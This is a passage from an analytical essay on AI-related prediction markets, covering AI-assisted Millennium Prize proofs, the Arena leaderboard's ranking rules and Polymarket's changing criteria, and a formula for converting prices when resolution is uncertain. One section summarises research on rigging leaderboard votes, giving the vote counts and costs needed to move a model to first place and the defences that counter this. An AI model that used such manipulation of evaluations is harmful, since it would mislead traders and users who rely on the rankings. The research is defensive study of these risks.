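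On September 8, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the result, which settles one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge posted the proof in a formal language that computers can check, rather than as a traditional paper. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the community behind the proof checker Lean has verified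 the proof.

Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't intend to seek the prize money for Navier–Stokes. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, calls the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". It also says the journey to the "required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous, and defends the unhurried pace of the institute's evaluations.

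This matters for a market on when the institute will next award a Millennium Prize. Octagon AI reported the market's price as 15 percent in April 2026, down from a peak of 40 percent in February. Within the next eight months, AI had helped to solve two of the problems, and the institute had made no award for either. The 15 percent may have been a reasonable forecast of a committee's decision, but it was badly misleading as a forecast of mathematical progress.

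Several play-money markets on the same kind of achievement use different tests. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires peer review and publication in a prestigious journal. If no journal publishes a version of the proof before the market closes, traders who bet on "No proof" will have a good claim to be paid, even though the proof appeared more than two years earlier. The market also distinguishes between human effort, an AI model and a collaboration. Alpöge's account best fits a collaboration, as it describes choosing the ideas to combine and then watching Claude pull ahead near the end.

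Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* goes by the date a proof becomes public. Alpöge's proof, found with a competitor's model, came first, so the answer should be No regardless of what journals do. In Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, the date a proof is posted determines which years resolve to Yes, but the market resolves only after most mathematicians accept the proof. Separating the event from its confirmation in this way would have helped the market on Strategy's bitcoin sale.

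Credit can be as hard to establish as the date. Under the criteria for Manifold's *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?*, people may design, train and prompt the AI but may not contribute any new mathematical insight. The Riemann proof seems to fail this test because Alpöge contributed ideas. The Navier–Stokes proof has a better chance of passing, since Daily Baltic writes that several mathematicians coordinated the agents without contributing as subject experts. A resolver would need detailed records of the work to be sure. One trader asked in the comments whether a human solution with significant help from AI would count, and under the criteria it probably wouldn't.

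Computer verification removes most doubts about whether a proof is valid, but it only confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the code. Mathematicians still have to check that this statement matches the famous problem, and a market question should include that step. Manifold's *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*, about an attempt in late 2025, did so by requiring mathematicians to accept the proof as a solution of the Millennium problem for the answer "Validated as correct". Other answers covered ways the proof might fail, including a bug in Lean itself, and the market would stay open as long as serious review continued.

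As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have reported a dispute over how any of these mathematics markets should resolve. The controversy over the Navier–Stokes proof that Quanta Magazine describes was among mathematicians, not traders.

Some forecasts about AI mathematics are bad under any reading of the question's criteria. Just before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't update their predictions regularly, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

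The surprise moved Kalshi's market on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. According to Mowshowitz, the price for a resolution before 2028 rose from about 5 percent to more than 50 percent in a week. The contract for a resolution before 2027 stood at 16 percent, with 37 days left to find and verify a proof. Mowshowitz considered that price too high.

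## Checking whether the resolution source can be manipulated

A resolver can apply clear criteria correctly and still declare a false outcome if the resolution source is wrong at the time. In June 2026, Kalshi had a market on whether the singer Malcolm Todd would reach number one on Spotify in the United States before the end of the month. Traders had put the chance at roughly 2.5 percent. According to Castle, which sells bot-detection software, Todd's song "Earrings" then jumped to the top of Spotify's daily chart, Kalshi resolved the market from that chart, and Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth place.

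Nobody has shown that the streams came from someone with a bet, and there is no evidence that Todd was involved. Kalshi seems to have followed its rules, so the resolution was not wrong. There was no criteria mismatch either, since the market was about the chart and the chart showed Todd in first place. The 2.5 percent may have been a fair estimate of the song's chances with real listeners, but traders who relied on it lost their money.

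Polymarket's "best AI model" markets have the same weak point. They pay out according to the Arena leaderboard's ranking at noon Eastern time on a given day, regardless of how that ranking was produced.

### From votes to a ranking

According to Arena's *FAQ*, a visitor enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and any later vote on that pair doesn't count. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a relative of the Elo system in chess, to find the scores that best fit all the votes together. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the estimated chance that a user prefers the first is

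1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

Users prefer the leader 64 percent of the time when it leads by 100 points, 51.4 percent when it leads by 10, and 50.1 percent when it leads by one.

These scores have a margin of error. Arena lists a model once it has 1,000 votes. I calculate that, against equally strong opponents, the margin is roughly 20 points either way after 1,000 votes and about 3 after 40,000. Arena describes models within 5 points of each other as statistically indistinguishable. A market on first place still has to resolve to a single winner when the two leaders are a fraction of a point apart.

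Some models win votes with longer and more heavily formatted answers. Style control corrects for this statistically by adjusting for an answer's length and its number of headers, bold phrases and list items, according to LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the original site. With the correction on, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose to third place in the hard-prompts category. The same votes produce two rankings, so a market's criteria have to specify which one applies.

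"Rank" can also mean two things. Since November 2025, Arena has given each model a unique rank by score. A separate "rank spread" shows the best and worst positions the model could hold within the margin of error. Two models with overlapping spreads are statistically tied, but only one can be first in the rank column.

### How the market rules changed

Polymarket has rewritten the criteria for these markets several times. Under the criteria for an August 2025 market that Struct reproduces, the company with the highest score with style control off won. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* gives criteria with style control on for a market that Google won, which had $2.4 million in volume. The words "Style Control On" in its title suggest that Polymarket offered both versions.

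By spring 2026 there were also markets on individual models. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* uses the score column, while its *Best AI model on May 8?* uses the rank column. Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 7?* also uses the rank column and adds an exclusion.

| Date of the check | Winner is a | Style control | Ordered by | Tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Company | Off | Score | Alphabetical order |
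| December 2025 | Company | On | Score | Alphabetical order |
| April 2026 | Model | Off | Score | Alphabetical order |
| May 2026 | Model | Off | Rank | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order |
| September 2026 | Model | Off | Rank | Unrounded score, then alphabetical order |

Arena's table rounds the scores, so under the April criteria two models could show the same score and alphabetical order would decide between them. The May criteria avoid this because Arena already gives every model a unique rank, so their tie-breaks should seldom matter. A year-long market on whether DeepSeek would have the top model in 2025, which Struct also reproduces, counted a tie for first place as a Yes.

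If Arena's site is down at noon, the market resolves using the first check after the site returns. The criteria differ on what happens if the site never returns. Polymarket's December, April and May markets would have used "another resolution source", which Polymarket didn't name. Its September market would have resolved to "Other". Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* resolves to No if the site closes permanently. The prices of "Other" in the September market and No in Accrue's market therefore include the small chance that the site shuts down.

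The September criteria exclude any model marked "AutoEval". Arena puts this label on early scores that come from a program trained on past votes instead of from human voters. In Arena's tests, the program picked the better of two models more than 90 percent of the time when their scores were over 10 points apart. It is useful for a first look at a new model but can't reliably show which of two leading models is ahead when they are a point apart.

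Both the May and September criteria treat any model that wasn't listed when the market opened as "Other". Polymarket opened the September market on August 21, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Claude Fable 5.1 joined the text ranking on September 2. If it went straight to first place, the market's answer for the best model was "Other", which had cost about 10 cents early in trading.

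### Two models less than a point apart

Suppose Tarn 5 and Corvid 3, a model from a rival laboratory called Corvid, lead the ranking. With style control off, Tarn 5 scores 1512.4 and Corvid 3 scores 1511.6, so the table shows 1512 for both. Tarn 5 writes longer answers with more headings, so with style control on, it falls to 1503, one point below Corvid 3's 1504.

| Criteria | What decides | Winner |
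|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1504 beats 1503 with style control on | Corvid |
| April 2026 | Both show 1512, and C comes before T | Corvid 3 |
| May 2026 | Tarn 5 has the higher rank | Tarn 5 |
| September 2026, if Tarn 5 still has an AutoEval label | Tarn 5 doesn't count | Corvid 3 |
| September 2026, if Tarn 5 came out after the market opened | Tarn 5 is first but not listed | Other |

A trader who correctly predicted that Tarn 5 would narrowly lead Arena's default-off ranking would have lost in four of the five cases. None of the results is good evidence about quality, because a gap of 0.8 points means about 501 voters in 1,000 would prefer Tarn 5.

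Arena can also reverse such a lead without any new votes. On May 12, 2026, it began counting votes from an experiment that had turned some ordinary chats into comparisons. It planned to add the experiment's votes from March to May over the following month, and warned that scores might shift slightly. It also corrected for two biases in those votes, including a preference for the answer on the left. In July, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards, but not the text leaderboard, from votes cast since July 1. Arena published its reasons, but a trader can't predict such changes by studying the models.

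### The cost of rigging the votes

Someone with a bet could also try to change the ranking by voting dishonestly. As with capturing a token vote, the attack makes sense only if the winnings would exceed the cost.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated such attacks offline using about 1.7 million past votes. Under ideal conditions, their best methods raised a model by about ten places with 20,000 added votes, and a few hundred votes produced a smaller gain. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places. The models they promoted started well below the top, so these results don't show how easily an attacker could change which model ranks first.

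They also tested defences. Suspending accounts that cast long runs of identical votes removed 80 percent of the gain from one simple manipulation method. A filter that discarded votes at odds with the models' past results was less effective. The best manipulation methods still gained six or seven places at the filter's strictest setting, compared with nine or ten at its loosest.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, gives figures more relevant to a market on first place. In their simulation, raising the second-placed model to first took 696 dishonest votes, and pushing the leader down to second took 557. Because an attacker can't choose which models appear, collecting those votes would have required submitting about 45,000 and 35,000 prompts, respectively.

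The researchers estimated that an attack would cost only $440 if Arena had no defences. Arena already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for suspicious users, and it was adding logins and further tests to keep out bots. If Arena rejected repeated prompts, an attacker would have to pay about $2.20 for each new one. At that price, moving a model from second place to first would cost nearly $100,000.

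The September market had a volume of $3,157 soon after it opened, so nobody had reason to spend even a fraction of that sum on winning it. The December 2025 market, with $2.4 million in volume, might have tempted somebody who already owned the necessary accounts. Their potential winnings would have depended on the open interest, which was probably far smaller than the volume.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) found that rankings of this kind were still vulnerable. The study used about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and let the attacker add up to 10 percent more. One method raised some models by as many as 20 places and every model below second place by at least one. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had been in more comparisons. Arena's full record is many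 times larger than this sample, so a real attacker would need more votes and would have to get past the live defences. The study proposes further safeguards against each type of attack.

Nobody appears to have documented a case of traders manipulating Arena, or any other AI leaderboard, to win a bet. Arena stated in the 2025 study with Google's researchers that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. The closest report concerns RoboArena, a robotics ranking. Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, wrote in June that its maintainers had seen some evidence of manipulation, but did not connect it to traders. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because in a close race an attacker could win with a shift too small for outsiders to notice.

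### Pushing a Bitcoin price at settlement

There is much better evidence that traders manipulate another kind of source. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied a Polymarket contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. Until August 2026, the contract settled on a single reading of the price at the close. Traders who held "up" shares could therefore profit by buying Bitcoin in the last few seconds, even if the price fell back right after.

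After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds before each close rose by about 50 percent. The increase was nearly four times as large when the contest was tight as when it wasn't. In tight contests, about a quarter of the late price move reversed within ten seconds, which should not happen if real news caused the move.

Dai and colleagues then picked out the 10 percent of periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, regardless of which side won. A side with a 90 to 100 percent chance of winning just before the close lost 1 percent of the time in normal periods, but 34 percent of the time when the unusual trading ran against it. Some of those upsets may not have involved deliberate manipulation, since heavy buying raises a price whatever the buyer's motive.

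Researchers identified 821 wallets as likely manipulators. These wallets made $8.2 million in these periods over two months, while retail traders lost $7.6 million. But the researchers chose the wallets by their profits in the same periods, so the group would look successful even if some members were just lucky.

A rule change provides stronger evidence. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and soon it was averaging over the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. In the 79 days before the change, 921 wallets had made $7.4 million from suspicious periods, but in the 79 days after it they made $8,000. Earlier good luck could explain part of that fall, but after the change, heavy late trading against the favourite also succeeded no more often than in normal periods.

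Arena's noon check resembles the old Bitcoin rule because a single reading decides the outcome. But an Arena score combines votes from a long period, so a burst of votes at 11:59 would barely move the score of a well-established model, and an attacker would have to start earlier. Dishonest votes also keep distorting the ranking until Arena finds and removes them, whereas a Bitcoin price can recover within seconds. Averaging Arena's scores over an hour would therefore do little to stop this kind of attack.

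### Private testing by large laboratories

AI companies have their own reasons to want a high rank, and Arena has allowed them a way to improve their chances. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for letting a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that Meta tested 27 versions between January and March 2025, Google 10 and Amazon 7. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points.

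Arena replied that the simulation was unrelated to its platform because the critics had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. It estimated the real benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrank to zero as new votes arrived. It also denied favouring large companies, saying any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed.

The two estimates differ mainly because they assume different spreads in the versions' measured scores. If those scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the best of ten will on average be 1.54*σ* above the mean, and the best of fifty 2.25*σ* above it. Gaining 100 points from ten versions therefore requires a *σ* of about 65, while gaining 11 points from fifty requires a *σ* of about 5, which is close to the random error expected after 3,000 votes. Arena's estimate is thus consistent with equally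 good versions whose scores differ only by luck, whereas the critics' estimate requires versions that really differ or scores based on very few votes.

The critics also entered the same model twice on the live site, and it scored 1069 and 1054. Arena attributed the difference to chance, since the margins of error overlapped. Even if Arena is right, the difference matters to a trader, because 11 or 15 points gained by chance can decide which model is first until enough new votes arrive.

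When the versions of a model really differ, a company that picks the best one is choosing what voters like, which Arena considers a good thing. It becomes a problem when the public gets a different model. Meta acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 optimised for Arena, and the ordinary version, Maverick, did significantly worse when Meta submitted it later. A market that settled between the two submissions would have resolved on the score of a model tuned for Arena.

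Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, still allows companies to test multiple versions privately. But a model on the leaderboard must be publicly available or be released within two weeks. If it hasn't been released yet, the company must confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested. Arena marks a score from private testing as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. Polymarket's September criteria exclude AutoEval scores but don't mention preliminary ones, so a model could apparently win on a preliminary score.

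Arena also publishes its ranking code and a log of changes to its method. In its 2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year. The current policy mentions only "a fraction" of the platform's data, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce the exact ranking that settles a market.

### Trading on a launch date

Private testing also creates inside information, because Arena shares the results with the company before the public sees them. An employee could bet on those results without changing the ranking.

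The best-known suspicions about insiders in AI markets concern release dates. The Information reported in December 2025 that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet on OpenAI releasing a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The Information did not report proof that the account owners worked at OpenAI or knew somebody who did. It also reported that more companies are making sure their rules against trading on confidential information cover prediction markets.

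If the account holders did know the date, their bets made the price a better forecast. The benefit may not last if other traders expect to lose to insiders and stop trading.

Someone who plans to rig a source buys the winning side early, as an insider would, which makes the price a better forecast of the resolution but a worse forecast of the truth. In both cases, outsiders see an account buy an unlikely outcome shortly before the market resolves that way. To tell manipulation from insider trading, they need evidence other than the reading that settled the market. For example, anyone could confirm on December 11 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, so that outcome was real. Spotify's corrected chart put "Earrings" in fourth place, which showed that the earlier chart was wrong.

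## Reading a probability from a price when resolution is uncertain

A rigged chart, a captured vote and a badly worded rule all make the chance that a market pays out on Yes differ from the chance that the event happens. The price reflects the chance of a Yes payout. To calculate the event's probability from the price, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the market is to pay out on Yes if the event happens, and how likely it is to do so if the event doesn't happen.

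### The correction

Let *q* be the chance of the event the reader cares about. Let *a* be the chance that the market resolves to No if the event happens, and *b* the chance that it resolves to Yes if the event doesn't happen. A Yes share can then pay out in two ways. Either the event happens and the resolver declares Yes, which has probability *q*(1 − *a*), or the event doesn't happen and the resolver declares Yes anyway, which has probability (1 − *q*)*b*. If traders know this and care only about their expected winnings, the price is roughly

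*m* = *q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (*m* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

Wrong resolutions and criteria mismatches both count towards *a* and *b*, because the formula compares the payout with the event, not the rules. In the Tarn market, the chance that Tarn releases its flagship under the name Tarn Nova adds to *a*, and the chance that the resolver mistakes an invitation-only preview for a release adds to *b*.

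The formula can also reveal a bad guess. If Yes costs 1 cent and a reader puts *b* at 2 percent, *q* comes out negative, so either the guess is too high or traders have overlooked the risk. Likewise, at a price of 97 cents, any *a* above 3 percent puts *q* above 100 percent.

If a market might pay neither side in full, converting its price to a probability requires an extra term. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) examined 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets and found that 3,491 (0.4 percent) ended in a 50–50 split, a void or some other unusual settlement. A 1 percent chance of a 50–50 split adds about half a cent to a 3-cent price and nothing to a 50-cent one.

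### Olympiad gold at 30 and 70 percent

Before the 2025 Olympiad, a gold medal for AI traded at about 70 percent on Manifold and 30 percent on real-money markets. Suppose that 70 percent was the true chance of a gold-standard result and that the real-money markets would never pay out on Yes without one, so that *b* is 0. Then 0.30 = 0.70 × (1 − *a*), and *a* is 0.57. If traders believed that a gold-standard result had a 57 percent chance of failing the real-money markets' stricter rules, that alone would explain the gap.

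We can't confirm from the prices that anyone believed this, because one equation can't determine both *q* and *a*. A *q* of 50 percent with an *a* of 0.40 also gives 30 cents, as does a *q* of 30 percent with no resolution risk. Manifold's price had its own *a*, since its rules also set conditions.

We can estimate *a* once the event has happened. In July 2026, AI systems got full marks on that year's Olympiad problems, so for anyone interested in gold-standard performance, *q* was 1. The formula then reduces to *m* = 1 − *a*. Polymarket's 2026 version of the market traded at 15 to 22 cents in August, which puts *a* at 78 to 85 percent, although the market had very little money in it.

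### A rare milestone at 3 cents

For a market on a rare AI milestone, with Yes at 3 cents, *a* at 0.05 and *b* at 0.02, the formula gives *q* = 0.01 / 0.93, or about 1.1 percent. If *b* is 0, it gives 0.03 / 0.95, or about 3.2 percent. A 2 percent chance of a mistaken Yes therefore cuts the estimate by about two thirds.

| Price of Yes | *q* if *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0 | *q* if *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.02 |
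|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 10 cents | 10.5% | 8.6% |
| 50 cents | 52.6% | 51.6% |
| 94 cents | 98.9% | 98.9% |

When an event is very unlikely, the resolver almost always has a chance to declare Yes by mistake. Each percentage point of *b* therefore lowers *q* by about a point, which is a third of a 3-cent price. At 50 cents, it lowers *q* by only half a point. The other error, *a*, hardly matters at 3 cents but matters a great deal near a dollar. At 94 cents, someone who ignores *a* will estimate a 6 percent chance that the event doesn't happen, when the real chance is about 1 percent.

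### Fees and locked-up money

The formula assumes that betting costs nothing. Traders lose part of the gap between bids and offers, may pay fees, and may earn nothing on their stake until they sell or the market resolves. For a long-dated question about AI, this lost return can distort the price more than any resolution error.

Suppose a market runs for a year, savings earn 4 percent a year, and everybody knows the event is impossible. Someone who buys No at 97 cents makes 3.1 percent, less than savings would earn. The price of Yes can therefore stay as high as 3.8 cents before anyone has a financial reason to correct it. In a four-year market, the limit is 14.5 cents. So the 3 cents in the example above might contain no information about the milestone. The effect is smaller if traders expect to sell early, and it shrinks or disappears if the platform pays interest on their stakes.

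Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, measured how far apart such frictions keep prices. They matched markets on more than 100,000 events across ten platforms between 2018 and 2025. Prices in equivalent markets on different platforms differed by 2 to 4 percent on average, even after allowing for trading costs. A trader could in principle buy Yes on one platform and No on the other for a total of 97 cents and be sure of receiving a dollar, but would have to leave money on both platforms until the markets resolve because the two positions don't cancel out.

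Their calculation also assumes that every market resolves according to its stated rules. Traders who remember that Kalshi and Polymarket settled the Cardi B question differently might reasonably pass up a 3-cent profit, so resolution risk could explain some of the gap. Small differences in the rules can matter too. Gebele and Matthes found that Kalshi's market on New York's highest temperature used a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's used one at LaGuardia Airport.

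A gap of 2 or 3 points between platforms is therefore weak evidence of resolution risk. The 40-point gap over the Olympiad is far too wide to come from trading costs.

### Prices during a dispute

*Price as Focal Point* (2026) notes that on platforms where token holders settle disputes, the displayed price combines traders' beliefs about the event with their expectations of the ruling, which casual readers can't tell apart. In a dispute over something that has already happened, the price reflects only the expected ruling. The price of Yes is 1 − *a* if the event happened and *b* if it didn't. When Yes in the Strategy market rose to 81 percent and then collapsed, the company had already sold its bitcoin, so traders were only changing their minds about how the market would resolve.

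Disputes that start before the deadline are harder to interpret, because voters can answer "too early" and send the market back to wait. Suppose Tarn had held its preview on June 10 and the question had gone to a vote in the middle of the month. Traders see a 20 percent chance that the voters will accept the preview as a release and an 80 percent chance that they will choose "too early". In that case, traders think there is a 30 percent chance that Tarn will open the model to everyone by June 30. A Yes share is then worth

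0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44.

A newspaper that reported a 44 percent chance of a public release would overstate the chance by almost half. Such cases are common, since more than half of the votes Liu and colleagues collected ended in "too early".

Anyone measuring how well a market predicted an event should therefore ignore prices from after the outcome became knowable. The available data make this difficult. Nechepurenko had no record of when outside evidence had settled each question, and didn't measure how prices moved around disputes. Because trading continues during a dispute, a study that uses the last price before settlement may be measuring how well traders predict the vote on the dispute, rather than the event itself.

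### Effects on accuracy scores

Researchers often judge probability forecasts by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 90 percent chance to an event that happens scores 0.01. If the market resolves to No anyway, the same forecast scores 0.81.

Over many markets, these errors can make a good forecaster of events look worse than someone who predicts the resolver. Suppose each event in a group has a 90 percent chance, *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.02. The share of markets that resolve to Yes is

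0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 81.2%.

A forecaster who always says 90 percent gives the events their correct probability but seems overconfident by nearly nine points, with an average score of 0.160. A trader who says 81.2 percent scores better, at 0.153. If every market had resolved in line with the event, the forecaster would have scored 0.090.

The same problem affects calibration. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that those given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. Finding that Polymarket's prices are well calibrated against Polymarket's own resolutions shows that traders predict those resolutions well. The prices would look just as well calibrated if a tenth of the resolutions were wrong, as long as traders had allowed for the errors.

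Testing how well prices forecast events requires a record of what happened that doesn't come from the oracle. Jia and colleagues compared pre-game prices in 1,136 Polymarket markets from the 2026 NBA season with game results from a sports database. On average, the prices were within 3 percentage points of how often teams won, and their Brier score was 0.203, compared with 0.250 for saying 50 percent every time. In another experiment, on 120 markets covering twelve subjects, Jia and colleagues took the outcomes from the oracle, so those scores measure how well prices forecast resolutions. Nobody seems to have built an independent record of outcomes for AI milestones, where disagreement over what happened is much more likely than in basketball.

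A market's format can make an error unavoidable. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, which had two declared winners, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi. Polymarket's format allowed only one, so anyone who had correctly backed the other lost. A market on the first laboratory to reach a milestone could fail the same way if two laboratories announce it together.

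### Whether an event happens, and when

Polymarket's accuracy figures can also look good because most of the events it lists don't happen. In March 2025, Polymarket reported that its markets were 90.4 percent accurate a month before resolution, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, note that 74 percent of Polymarket's Yes/No markets have resolved to No, so someone who always predicted No would have been 74 percent accurate.

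They therefore looked at events that did happen, collecting 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes and ceasefires, and finding the first news report of each. Of the 193 events with a contract trading, 109 (56 percent) had their most heavily traded contract at 50 cents or more one day before that report. The same was true of all 51 comparison events, which were central-bank decisions whose dates traders knew in advance.

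Many of the misses were about timing. Polymarket often lists one question with several deadlines, which Fan and colleagues call a ladder. A week before the United States struck Iran on February 28, 2026, traders expected a strike to come later than it did. Yes cost 20 cents for a strike by February 28, 63 cents for one by March 31 and 75 cents for one by December 31. Dividing 20 by 75 gives an implied 27 percent chance that a strike would come by February 28 if it came by the end of the year.

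Fan and colleagues measured how much information 282 such ladders contained about whether each event would happen and about when. To measure information about whether, they compared prices with how often similar events happen. To measure information about when, they compared prices with a forecast that had the same overall probability but gave the event an equal chance of happening on each remaining day. Prices added 0.25 bits per ladder per day about whether and 0.04 about when, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Only about an eighth of the information concerned timing, and the margin of error for the timing information includes zero. One day before the first report, they could read a date from the ladder for 42 events. These dates were a median of 18 days later than the events.

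Reading the whole ladder of contracts makes warnings somewhat more reliable. When the ladder implied at least a 50 percent chance of an event within seven days, the event followed 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 24.1 percent for warnings read from a single contract. But the ladder gave warning of only 18.8 percent of such events, compared with 43.5 percent for the single contract.

The study didn't cover AI markets. A model launch probably resembles a military strike more than an interest-rate decision, because the company chooses the date and may keep it secret. The Claude 5 market is consistent with this. In May, its traders expected a release by the end of September but not by the end of June, and the model came out on June 9.

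If there is no chance of a mistaken Yes (*b* is 0) and the chance of a mistaken No, *a*, is the same for every deadline, the factor 1 − *a* cancels when one price is divided by another. The implied timing is then right, even though every price is too low. A chance of a mistaken Yes doesn't cancel. Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance of happening this month and a 30 percent chance of happening this year. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.02 for both contracts, the prices are about 3 and 31 cents. The implied chance that the event comes this month, if it comes this year, rises from about 3 percent to more than 9. In practice, *a* is also likely to be highest for a deadline just after the event, because evidence may arrive too late. Strategy's sale resolved to No in the May contract and to Yes in the June one.

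### How large the problem is for AI

One reason to trust the prices is that traders rarely dispute a resolution. Mahrous and Di Pietro had oracle records for 529,408 Polymarket markets, and traders had disputed only 1,634 of them, or 0.31 percent. Many of those disputes merely corrected a premature proposal. Fan and colleagues used the first qualifying news report of each event to work out how 351 markets should have resolved, and Polymarket's resolution agreed in 345. Traders can also profit from noticing a resolution risk that others have missed, which should push the price towards the right level. The 30 percent price on Olympiad gold may reflect such trading.

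The audit probably makes Polymarket look more reliable than it is, because Fan and colleagues excluded events that a single report couldn't settle and events where the date they found conflicted with the market. The first criterion would often exclude questions about artificial general intelligence.

The average dispute rate also hides large differences between markets. Mahrous and Di Pietro grouped them by what the rules name as the source:

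| Source named in the rules | Markets | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The market's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment reference, such as a box-office tracker | 475 | 3.79% |

Sports officials settled 40 percent of these markets, which lowers the average considerably. The entertainment figure is based on only 18 disputes, but markets on whether a public figure or news outlet would mention a certain word also had a high rate, 1.64 percent. The study has no category for AI. Markets on model releases often rely on a consensus of credible reporting, so they probably resemble mention markets more than football markets.

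Difficult wording was another warning sign. Mahrous and Di Pietro compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23 percent higher odds of a dispute. This doesn't prove that the wording caused the disputes, since complicated events may need complicated rules. A reader also can't use such signs to pick out the markets that will be disputed. Even among the 5 percent of markets that the study's model rated riskiest, only about 1.7 percent ended in a dispute.

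Disputes are concentrated in large markets, which journalists are most likely to quote. The 0.31 percent of markets with a dispute had 8.6 percent of the trading volume. However, part of that volume resulted from the disputes themselves, as in the market on Zelensky's suit.

Even the higher dispute rates imply few wrong resolutions. Suppose an AI market has a 1.6 percent chance of a dispute and voters get a quarter of disputes wrong. The chance of a wrong resolution through a dispute is then 0.4 percent. This barely changes the probability implied by a 50-cent price and lowers the one implied by a 3-cent price by less than half a percentage point. A market would have to be unusually vague or rely on an easily rigged source for *b* to reach the 2 percent in the example above. The optimists are probably right about wrong resolutions in most AI markets.

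Dispute rates are a much weaker guide to criteria mismatches, which seldom cause disputes because the resolver has followed the rules. Polymarket's 2025 Olympiad market seems to have drawn none. So *a* can be above one half even when the dispute rate is near zero. The late collapse in the price of Yes in the 2026 version suggests that traders don't always price this risk well. Even if the price accounts for the risk perfectly, a reader who doesn't know *a* can't recover *q* from it.

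Settling the disagreement would take an audit of several hundred resolved AI markets, including undisputed ones. Judges who hadn't seen the prices or resolutions would decide whether the event in each title had happened and, separately, what the criteria required. Comparing their answers with the resolutions would give estimates of *a* and *b*, and show how much of each comes from wrong resolutions or from mismatches between titles and criteria. Among 300 markets, an error rate of 1 percent would produce about three errors, and a rate of 5 percent about fifteen.

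Testing whether traders price the risk correctly would require pairs of markets on the same event, one with strict rules and one with loose rules. If traders price it correctly, the average price gap between the strict and loose markets should equal the difference in how often they resolve to Yes. The matched markets that Gebele and Matthes collected would be a place to start, although only about 6 percent of events appeared on more than one platform. The test would have to use prices from before each outcome became knowable, which would require establishing those dates first.

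## Writing an AI question that resolves cleanly

A reader who suspects that a market's criteria don't match its title has to guess at *a* and *b*, but the question's author can reduce both before anyone trades. Working in a fixed order helps because later choices depend on earlier ones.

### From a decision to an observable event

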